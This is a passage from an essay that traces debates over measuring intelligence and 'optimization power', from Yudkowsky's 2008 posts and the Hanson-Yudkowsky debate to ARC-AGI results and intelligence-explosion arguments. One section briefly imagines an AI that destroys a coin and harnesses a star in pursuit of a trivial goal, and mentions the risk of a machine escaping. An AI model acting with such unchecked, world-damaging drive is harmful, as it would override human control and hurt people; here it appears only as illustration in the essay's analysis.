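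Yudkowsky interpreted the score as how surprised an observer would be by the result if nothing were optimizing. A highly optimized result is then strong evidence of an optimizer. One commenter pointed out an exception. If any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there is none, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how well one expects an optimizer to do.

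The calculation also needs a ranking of outcomes by preference, and an observer may not know what an alien or a machine prefers. Suppose that 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, the result scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky guarded against this with a version of Occam's razor, by which a goal is worth attributing to something only if it shortens the total description of what happens. Attributing a goal to the coin saves nothing, because describing the wish takes as many bits as describing the sequence. A goal does shorten the description of Deep Blue, because an opponent can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Dennett had a similar reason for taking the "intentional stance", a term Yudkowsky also used.

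### Easy problems that earn enormous scores

Legg, who had published his own measure the year before, objected in the comments on the September post. He wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, but that a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a deceptive structure.

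Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. If the task is to choose a whole number between minus 500 million and plus 500 million, zero is one of about a billion possibilities, so choosing it scores about 30 bits. With ten such numbers, choosing zero for all ten scores about 300 bits, and adding more numbers raises the score without limit. A program that only prints zeros gets the maximum score however many numbers there are.

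Yudkowsky replied that Legg was confusing the work of the programmer with the work of the program. A superhuman programmer might find Deep Blue as easy to write as a program for the Fibonacci numbers, but Deep Blue would steer chess games just as effectively. Likewise, people make no effort to regulate their heartbeat, although part of the brain works at it constantly. He wanted to distinguish the effort a problem seems to require, the optimization power that goes into solving it, and the intelligence of whoever solves it.

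Legg said he had already come across most of these points in his own work and they did not help. Another commenter suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing scores. Legg answered that one could always list the points in a space from most to least desirable and pick the first, but anyone who could make the list had essentially solved the problem. In his last comment, he pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered the number as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a huge score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

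In October the philosopher Toby Ord compared two tasks for a program that has to output 10 million bits. In one task, no two neighboring bits may be the same. In the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the rule about neighbors, 0101… and 1010…. (Ord described them as all ones and all zeros, a slip that does not affect the count.) There are 2^10,000,000 possible strings, so either solution scores

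−log₂ (2 ÷ 2^10,000,000) = 9,999,999 bits,

one bit short of the maximum. Many more strings make a good song, so the song scores less. Yet a few lines of code can produce the alternating string, and Ord thought that a program able to produce the song would be doing more of the work of intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string looks easy only because people see the pattern at once and invent the short program without noticing the effort. If a program tried strings at random and a tester told it only "good" or "bad", the alternating string would be harder to find than the song. A later commenter replied that if the tester reported how close each attempt was, the alternating string would again be much easier. Both were right, and together their points support Legg, because how hard a target is to find depends on the feedback and the search method, and the formula includes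 neither.

Yudkowsky made a better argument using checkers. Researchers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers, so its play is as predictable as water running downhill. If predictable solutions deserve no credit, then playing perfect checkers takes no optimization power. He thought this was absurd, and in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* he called the program the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers, though perhaps not the most efficient.

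By Chalmers's test, much of this dispute was verbal. Legg and Yudkowsky agreed that a simple program can find the lowest point of a smooth valley, and that chance would almost never find it. They disagreed about whether to call what the program had "the power of a mind". Legg was right to object, since readers would expect a powerful mind to be able to do difficult things. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) shows how much improbability and difficulty can differ. Finding the missing number in a sum can be as improbable by chance as finding values that make a logical formula true, but any calculator can subtract, while nobody knows a fast method that works for every logical formula. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a result departs from chance, but a poor one of ability.

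### Wealth, efficiency and eight criteria

Hanson raised a different kind of objection in October, when he asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky had faced a similar question in September, when a commenter pointed out that amputating a man's limbs would apparently make him less intelligent. He had replied that the man would lose power, but that intelligence meant using time, computation, senses and muscles efficiently.

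He now defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the phrase that Muehlhauser later adopted. He measured efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. "Cross-domain" meant finding ways to reach a goal through unfamiliar parts of the world. For example, people drilled miles underground for geothermal energy to light their homes, a method unknown to the candle makers of earlier centuries, who had the same goal.

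This answers Hanson's question about wealth only if it is clear what counts as a resource. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can now achieve far more than Einstein with a few keystrokes. Counting the money as a resource gives the sensible result that he is not smarter than Einstein, but the formula doesn't specify whether to count it, or whether the password is a resource or part of what the man knows.

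Hanson also thought that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He recommended what economists call a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. A researcher can then ask how much the output would rise if the system had a little more memory or time.

Yudkowsky responded on 29 October with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), the fourth of five posts on the subject published on consecutive days, according to the archive at GreaterWrong (2008). He listed his criteria for a definition, one of which mentions a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it.

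| | Criterion | Yudkowsky's reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Separate form from function | Something indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build an airplane |
| B | Give a quantity | Engineers need to calculate lift, and not only to note whether a machine has left the ground |
| C | Don't tie it to humans | An IQ test is like a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon |
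| D | Allow comparison of minds with different utility functions | Average utility won't do as a score, since multiplying all of a mind's utilities by 5 changes nothing about what it wants |
| E | Recognize intelligence by observation | An observer can't always assume in advance what a system wants, or that it wants anything |
| F | Give credit for creative shortcuts | Outside the rules of chess, a player can take the opponent's queen off the board |
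| G | Provide a practical test, if possible | This conflicts with D and F, and his own definition gives it up |
| H | Match the obvious cases | Something that can build a sphere around a star to collect its energy should score high, and something that couldn't build a wooden wagon should not |

He thought that production functions would have trouble with D and E. Economists can add up different inputs and outputs because markets price them, but somebody has to set the prices, and "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". A more powerful system might value the same resources quite differently. Information is especially awkward because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one.

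These are good reasons not to measure intelligence in dollars. But Hanson had said his objection held even if one measured output Yudkowsky's way, and Yudkowsky's own example shows why. In it, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion.

| | The 40-bit mind | The 80-bit mind |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
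| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 |
| Random guesses needed to do as well, on average | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 2^80, about 1.2 trillion trillion |

Dividing bits by operations makes the two minds equally efficient. Yet if each guess took only one operation, the 40-bit mind would have done hardly better than blind guessing. Blind guessing with the same number of operations as the 80-bit mind would reach only about 41 bits, and reaching 80 bits would take about 600 billion times as many operations. Bits are logarithms and operations are not, so a ratio of the two has no clear meaning. Yudkowsky drew a milder conclusion, that the minds might not be equally well designed and that the 80-bit one was probably better. A commenter added that the figures don't show what either mind would do with the other's resources, information that a production function would provide.

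Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences". A partial ordering ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. If one mind outperforms another with the same resources, it ranks higher. That was enough for the comparison he cared about most, between people and natural selection. He expected that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce things "overwhelmingly superior to biology". But a partial ordering can't rank two minds if one does better on a small computer and the other on a large one.

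Hanson's objection about efficiency therefore stands, and it was the one most relevant to the forecast. Yudkowsky described the question as part of their long-running disagreement about the Singularity. An intelligence explosion depends on how much ability an AI gains from each round of investment in itself, and a single ratio of output to resources can't show whether those gains grow or shrink. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) came much closer to Hanson's framing. It proposed that each side write down its "return on investment" curves and state which ones it thought history had already ruled out, which would have shifted part of the argument from definitions to evidence.

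### Why a high score is not the same as danger

Even a perfect calculation of optimization power would not measure the threat a system poses. *How to measure optimisation power* describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. The extra bits would give nobody a reason to fear the AI. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization* (2012), a repost of the September essay, observed that refrigerators and oil refineries count as powerful optimizers if power is measured by counting states.

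A more serious problem is that a destructive AI can score low. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a sphere around a star to power an endless search for evidence that the coin might still exist. It scores about one bit, because about half of all outcomes were already as good by its own ranking. The formula leaves out everything the AI did to the rest of the world, since the AI has no preferences about it, but the warnings about AGI were mainly about this kind of damage. Yudkowsky's own essay includes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes one bit.

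The score also depends on the setting. One commenter on the September post imagined two identical computers underground on the moon, only one of which has enough energy to get itself out. They should score the same if the aim is to measure the software's intelligence, but not if it is to measure the risk of escape. A similar issue came up in 2012, when a critic complained that the measure gives the highest score to an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. The reply was that an AI due to be smashed in a year would achieve nothing by exhaustive search, because it would run out of time. That works if the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline, but then it no longer measures the algorithm alone.

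None of this damages the informal argument of September 2008, which required only that some process could steer the world into a state people would hate. In the comments on that post, Lara Foster and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI that maximized human satisfaction would take away people's autonomy, and neither needed to measure anything in bits. Using bits exposed the argument about risk to objections it could have avoided.

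### Attempts to repair the measure

Some later proposals take time into account. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a puzzle with eight states, one of which is the solution. A machine that solves it scores 3 bits, and a machine that solves it twice scores 6, although the machine is no better the second time. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reopened the October essay for discussion, Richard Kennaway asked whether the unit should be bits per second. He immediately noted the drawback that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. The research group Dovetail now defines "optimization power" as optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, and acknowledges that the terminology "has not yet settled down".

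*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability, the chance of doing at least as well if the agent had not acted. This improves on a simple count of possible worlds, which would miss that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. But someone has to supply the default, and the commenter who gave the taco example thought that working out the correct one was "the entire problem", because it amounts to already knowing which tasks are hard.

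The same essay tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three should count for more when second place is nearly as good as first. However, utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the score must not change when someone rescales them. Measuring every outcome from the worst one solves this but makes the score sensitive to disasters that never happen. A proposal by John Wentworth treats maximizing utility as a way of shortening descriptions, but the "bits" it counts are actually units of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the score. The essay ends with the search for a suitable measure still open.

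Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), formally states the properties a measure should have and shows that no measure can have them all. It calls this "negative evidence" for the hope of a theory of optimization comparable to Claude Shannon's theory of information, and offers a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up one of the properties. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) adds that a ranking alone provides no way to average a system's performance over time. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* accepts these limits and defines an optimizer's "work" only relative to a stated set of possibilities, a probability measure and a list of objectives. Abel and colleagues took the same view of agency in 2025. The measure of goal-directedness that Rajcic and Søgaard criticized that year resembles Yudkowsky's test of whether a goal helps with prediction, but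 doesn't use his count of outcomes.

Measuring the optimization power of a deployed AI system would be difficult. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could calculate it exactly for the vast majority of real problems, and he regarded it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. His 2008 essays give no score even for Deep Blue, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doesn't score a working system either.

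Scoring a chatbot this way would require choosing a baseline. Suppose it writes a correct thousand-character answer. Compared with random typing, the answer would score thousands of bits, but most of them would be for writing English at all, and a fluent wrong answer would score nearly as many. If the baseline is instead other chatbots' answers, and half of those are correct, the same answer scores one bit.

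## General ability or a generic method: could learning from data be enough?

A count of bits describes what a process achieves, but not how it became able to do so. AGI forecasters needed to know how, because the answer determined whether to watch for faster computers, bigger stores of knowledge or a new idea. Goertzel and Yudkowsky came close to discussing this on SL4 in April 2002, but they focused mostly on the words "general" and "pattern".

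### "General" against "generic"

Yudkowsky had written that evolution, search trees and artificial neural networks are "fully generic" processes, which people can apply to any problem but which usually solve only a tiny fraction of its cases. He thought AI projects tended to mistake that fraction for the whole problem. Goertzel disagreed, holding that any black-box search, meaning one that looks for good solutions without knowing how the problem works inside, has a kind of general intelligence. He thought such a search used too many resources, while human brains got far more general intelligence out of each unit of time and space.

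In his reply of 14 April 2002, *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky traced the disagreement to two definitions of a pattern. Goertzel's definition, which rests on simplicity, says that a pattern in a string of 1s and 0s is anything similar to the string that a shorter program can produce. For example, if a million-digit string repeats 01 almost throughout, a program that prints 01 half a million times is a pattern in it, because it produces nearly the same string from a much shorter description.

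Yudkowsky defined Y as a pattern in X if Y gives a useful approximation of X and takes less computation. He was thinking about a "seed AI", a program meant to improve its own design, which should keep a shortcut only if running it repeatedly takes less computation than finding the answer another way. He also distrusted similarity. Two programs may calculate the Fibonacci numbers by different methods and look nothing alike, yet either can replace the other. Blanking out one instruction in a working program leaves it looking almost identical but makes it useless.

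The two definitions rank Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, the world champion it played, in opposite orders. Deep Blue's procedure is vastly simpler than whatever went on in Kasparov's head, so by Goertzel's definition the machine had the stronger chess patterns. Yudkowsky pointed out that the two were about equally good when Kasparov searched 1.8 moves per second and Deep Blue 2 billion. By Yudkowsky's definition Kasparov's patterns were enormously stronger, because they let him play as well with far less search. His figure for Deep Blue is about ten times too high, as the machine examined roughly 200 million positions a second in the 1997 match, but the corrected ratio is still about 110 million to one, so the example still holds.

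Goertzel and Yudkowsky would have had little left to dispute if both had given up the word "general". They agreed that evolution can work on a huge variety of problems and that it wastes computing power. Goertzel called this an inefficient kind of general intelligence, while Yudkowsky called it genericity.

Yudkowsky proposed a test that needs neither word. It measures how much easier a wide range of problems becomes to solve when a given process or body of knowledge is available. For neural networks to pass, he wrote, having one as a knowledge base would have to make many problems much more tractable, and solving them in theory with unlimited computing power would not count. He thought that neural networks failed, but he was judging them as a method, before they have learned anything. Neither he nor Goertzel, in the passage he was answering, said what to expect of a particular network trained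 on an enormous amount of data.

### Definitions under which only learning counts

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which excludes skills a system has not learned. He told the AGI list in 2007 that a system's intelligence depends on whether it solves problems by design or by learning, not on which problems it can solve at a given moment. Windows XP could do much more than Windows 3.1, but he didn't consider it more intelligent. He also didn't count an algorithm as intelligent for finding the best answer by checking every possibility. To qualify, a system has to run on finite hardware, accept tasks nobody prepared it for, respond in real time and learn from experience. Deep Blue had finite hardware and played against a clock, but it could not handle a task it wasn't built for, such as playing checkers.

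François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reached a similar view in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He reasoned that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or hand-written rules, so skill alone shows little about a system's intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, applies the same idea to AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defining it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

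Wang and Chollet would both deny that a chess computer is intelligent, but they look for different evidence. Wang sets conditions on how a system works, and in 2007 he thought it was too early to measure intelligence numerically. Chollet compares results, and he designed puzzles that anyone can run as a test.

Neither definition corresponds very closely to how dangerous a system is. A program with a fixed ability to break into computers could do great harm yet have no intelligence by Wang's standard. Learning still matters to the argument about risk, because if a system can pick up skills that nobody gave it, its developers can't list in advance what it will be able to do.

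Labels aside, the central question was how to engineer broad competence. A general-purpose learner might achieve it with enough data. It might instead come from knowledge and special-purpose modules that people build by hand, or require a new insight into architecture, the overall design of a mind.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, and neither needed to define intelligence to do so. Their test case was Cyc, a database of everyday facts that Douglas Lenat and his staff had been entering by hand since the 1980s in a logical language that a program can reason with. Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, had rewritten some of its own rules, improved a little and then stalled. He concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that people should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to read and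 learn for itself.

Hanson found this reasonable. He admired the size of the database and expected serious AI projects to import it, even if some other architecture worked better. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Zack M. Davis quotes Hanson's claims that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings", and that it was "pure fantasy" to think one could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture.

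Hanson argued more broadly that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. His example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book of their exchange, is Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, videoconferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. He understood very early what those tools would look like, but his team never became radically productive, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding. Hanson therefore doubted that even a visit to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. By 2011 Hanson was also arguing that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to run old methods with more computing power.

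Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He suggested replacing every English name in such a system with a random symbol and checking what it could still do. He thought Deep Blue would play as before, while Cyc might still count but would know nothing about the real world. He compared programs of this kind to "a tape recorder playing back human words", and wrote in the debate that adding a huge amount of such "fake knowledge" at huge expense still did nothing.

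He thought they lacked the equivalent of brain circuitry, which people overlook because they can't observe it in themselves. He noted that human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, so he attributed most of the difference between people and chimpanzees to better algorithms. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. In a public debate in 2011, he estimated that about ten insights were still missing.

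Yudkowsky also argued in that debate that humans' architecture had let them outcompete animal species that had a head start of millions of years. Hanson countered with a thought experiment in which a group of people are given slightly better brains and left in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had already accumulated.

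### Scoring the predictions

In 2023 a LessWrong user reviewed the debate and its sequels, about 700 pages in all, to see who had been right. The user judged this by how much the following years would have surprised each debater's readers.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was clearly right |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | The copy, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky looked right, though both had been very unsure |
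| Will AI designs converge, so that developers can share improvements? | Yes | Probably not | Hanson was clearly right |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or on algorithms? | Computing power and accumulated content | Algorithms | Hanson was right |
| Will AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Yes | Much less, given the right architecture | Unclear, leaning toward Hanson |
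| Will it take a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear, and dependent on the reading |

Overall the scorecard put Hanson slightly ahead. The verdict on Cyc is the safest of the six. Hanson himself allowed in 2011 that its content might be insufficient or in the wrong format, and the large language models that came later learned from ordinary writing without importing any of it. (A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and chatbots are built on such models.)

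Several readers thought the scorecard rated Hanson too highly. One objected that his enthusiasm for Cyc showed he expected each skill to need custom engineering, so a single network learning everything from text should have astonished him. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had taken a similar view a year earlier, in the discussion where Davis quoted Hanson. He wrote that Yudkowsky looked unusually good on "domain-specific" versus "domain-general" engineering, while Hanson looked merely typical.

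Christiano's own example was research on analogies. Hanson used to ask AI researchers how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in twenty years, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had answered 5%. Her field's classic test consists of puzzles about strings of letters, such as what z should turn into if a turns into ab. Christiano tried ten of these on OpenAI's general-purpose language model at the time, and it got nine right.

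But Christiano also thought the record went against Yudkowsky on the importance of big insights, because most differences in performance came from scale and engineering more than from clever ideas. The LessWrong developer habryka replied that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later Davis counted 290 contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as counterevidence. The long list of contributors fits Hanson's description of a community of tool builders much better than it fits the idea of ten discoveries, though it doesn't show that every contribution was an insight.

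Some of the scoring depended on what Yudkowsky and Hanson had meant. Yudkowsky later said he had predicted, against Hanson, that simple architectures would generalize across many domains, and he remembered arguing that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The scorecard's author searched the book for that passage and did not find it. Yudkowsky had made the narrower claim that a machine could hardly match people at a job like biology research without a whole mind that could learn other jobs too. A reviewer of the scorecard compared predictions that people can still argue about after the event to astrology.

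Disagreement about computing power was more substantial. One commenter asked what would have happened if somebody had sent today's AI chips, or only the research papers, back to 2008. They believed the papers alone would have taken people a long way, even on the hardware of the time. Others observed that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so Yudkowsky's desktop was not as absurd as it sounded. The reply was that models small enough to run on a laptop were much worse than the best ones and could not keep learning there.

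### Compute, data and algorithms

By late 2026, there was more evidence that one learner can serve many purposes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, and finished a Pokémon game. Hand-built modules, which Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied, have played little part in this. The evidence also counts against his "pure fantasy" remark, although whether such systems have reached human level is a separate dispute.

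Still, language models do not learn from entirely raw data, or from text alone. Developers train them in two main stages. The models first learn to predict an enormous quantity of text, and then learn by trial and error, from rewards, to do things such as solve science problems and write code. The first stage requires the accumulated human content that Hanson emphasized. The second resembles a case Yudkowsky cited in 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied at the time that his view had always allowed narrow tools to make fast progress without much content. Go is indeed narrow, but programming and science are much less so.

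The question of whether computing power or algorithms matter more looks different now than it did in 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms, though Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

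It is also far beyond what a desktop could do. A processor doing 100 billion operations a second, generous for a home computer of 2008, would need about three million years to perform 10^25 operations. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's guess, since he was talking about running a mind somebody had already designed, and no experiment can rule out a program nobody has written. But the guess was badly wrong as a guide to how people would build capable machines.

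Many of the gains credited to better algorithms may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The improvement in data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the improvement in model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so better data helped old designs about as much as new ones.

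The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people assembling such collections drew on the whole web and trained one program to predict which text would improve another program. Hanson was right that content would matter a great deal, but he didn't foresee that software would do most of the selecting.

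Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's upper figure, and big models may be less sensitive to data quality. They also think new designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits, and an experiment with small models can't detect that benefit.

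Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a related reason why compute and algorithms have no fixed shares of progress. Many innovations bring a larger benefit in larger training runs. In his invented example, a design that saves about 10% of the cost of a small run makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The algorithm and the compute produce this gain together, so it can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

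One recent change does look like a big insight. Late in 2024, developers began to release "reasoning models", which are trained with rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. According to a comment of November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the best models then began to improve about twice as fast on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models did not speed up by a similar factor until a year later. Many people attribute that later change to AI now helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the same training method late. If so, a single idea roughly doubled the rate of improvement at two companies. But Yudkowsky had imagined ideas with much larger effects, and this one built on models that had already learned from a large part of what people have written.

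### Learning from a few examples

Wang and Chollet would reserve judgment on all of this, because a model that has read nearly everything may have little left to learn. Chollet's puzzles are meant to test whether a solver can learn something new. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of one colored grid turning into another and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

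These games come close to the test Yudkowsky proposed for Cyc, because they contain no English names to repeat. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It did this partly by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for planning moves. A system that had learned mostly from data was writing the kind of rules that Lenat's staff had typed in by hand.

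Results on the puzzles also allow a rough version of the 2002 test of whether having a network makes other problems easier to solve. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles and nothing else. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from an open language model and had it write and test small programs that transform the grids. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the winning entries in the annual competition.

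| System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vakde's network, trained only on ARC puzzles | 7% | |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 24.03% | |
| Frieder's system, built on a language model (public leaderboards) | 87.22% | 75.56% |
| Winners of the 2026 competition (private tests) | 91.25% | 72.56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only the notes it chooses to write | | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its earlier reasoning | | 99.9% |

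The gap between 7% and 87% suggests that a trained language model makes unfamiliar puzzles much easier to solve, which is what Yudkowsky had required of a general process. He was right that an untrained neural network is a weak tool, but he mistakenly treated this as a limit on the method. Training on enough data could make the generic process general by his own standard. Goertzel thought the main problem with such methods was how many resources they needed, and that view has held up better.

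Frieder also used far more computing power and a good deal of engineering, so the gap is not due entirely to what the language model had learned. He compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to fit on a single workstation graphics card for the ARC-AGI-3 games, trained it further by trial and error, and rewrote the software that manages its memory. He attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component, much as Hanson would have expected.

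The two Astra scores show how much depends on memory. OpenAI had found something similar in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after OpenAI let the model retain its reasoning and summarize long histories. In Frieder's system, too, the model's parameters stay the same while it plays. It keeps what it finds out about a game in its context (the text it is currently working with) or in files, where it records confirmed rules, failed hypotheses and reusable scripts. Somebody could argue with Wang about whether the model itself learns or only the model together with its files, but that would be a dispute about the word "learn". Whether this kind of learning can accumulate over months of varied work, as a person's does, is a factual question that games lasting a few hours can't settle.

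The scores also don't show how efficient these systems are by Chollet's definition, which counts earlier experience too. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than most people, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Vakde, who calls sample efficiency the most important problem in AI, excludes large language models from the comparison for this reason, and considers the puzzles still unsolved for systems that start with little data.

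Yudkowsky's case for a missing insight now rests on the fact that nobody has built a machine that becomes broadly competent from roughly as much experience as a child gets. The human brain may therefore still use an algorithm that AI researchers haven't found. How much that matters for forecasts depends partly on the supply of data. Patel and Han point out that people can improve a fixed stock of human text only so far, and they didn't test whether text written by AI can extend it. If it can, developers may never need to find a system that learns more from less data, but otherwise they will.

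## One quantity or many separate skills

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a machine being better than its makers at building machines. A machine that can learn almost any skill from data may still lack this ability. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

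The idea that machines could keep designing more intelligent machines is easiest to believe if intelligence is a single quantity. Each machine would use its intelligence to build a machine with more, which would then do the same. But if "intelligence" is only a name for many separate abilities, a machine might improve enormously at some of them without getting any better at designing machines, and the growth would stop there. Two bloggers made versions of this objection in 2011.

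### Hanson's "betterness" and Szabo's specialists

Hanson's version was a parody called *The Betterness Explosion*, which he posted on Overcoming Bias in June. In it, someone discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds this person can build better businesses, win elections or raise a better army, and may soon rule the world, so everyone had better hope the discoverer is nice. Hanson expected readers to find this silly. Betterness is a summary of what people want from many different things, and nobody expects to find a unified theory of it. He thought intelligence was a similar summary, an average of ability over many mental tasks.

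He did expect machines to overtake people at nearly all of those tasks eventually, but he found a "local explosion" implausible. In that scenario, one project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that at first loses to a single person with ordinary tools and within weeks takes over the world. He pictured both brains and software as large collections of modules. Teams everywhere improve software modules and sell each other the results, so a single project would have to outdo all of them together.

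Hanson also argued that intelligence need not be a single quantity just because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared component of these scores g. Hanson pointed out that g would appear even if the modules in people's brains varied independently, because most tasks use many modules. Suppose there are ten modules, and each test score is the sum of six chosen at random. Two tests will share 3.6 modules on average, so their scores will have an average correlation of about 0.6, even though the strength of one module doesn't predict the strength of another.

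Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, had attacked the idea of general intelligence that January on his blog, Unenumerated. He argued that modern economies work by extreme specialization, and that people had been mechanizing human intelligence in small pieces for centuries, starting with arithmetic and going on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece had its own period of explosive growth, but intelligence in general had none. Szabo thought that even if somebody built a generally intelligent machine, specialized machines would easily outcompete it.

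Szabo drew a second argument from his work with evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve designs by varying them and keeping the best. Such a program needs a way to score each design, usually a simulation, and it learns about the world only as far as the simulation is accurate. John Koza had spent about 20 years evolving programs this way and, by Szabo's count, had produced about 20 useful inventions, largely in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo wrote that using the method to improve itself was useless, because nobody can find out what a future run will do without running it.

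The first commenter did answer the economic argument, writing that no economic principle rules out a generally intelligent machine and that companies have a market incentive to build one, since Google wants to be able to answer any question. But the same comment began by objecting that "the Singularity" simply means the time when a computer first passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Szabo did not respond to the point about markets. He replied that this was one definition among many and asked which of the infinitely many possible Turing tests the commenter meant. They then discussed how skilled the judges should be and the terms of a bet between Mitch Kapor and Kurzweil. Another commenter made more progress by dropping the disputed word, writing that once a machine can do nearly everything an average person can do through a computer, the economy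 will change a great deal, whether or not anyone calls the machine generally intelligent.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers had already worked out a more thorough reply in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

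1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
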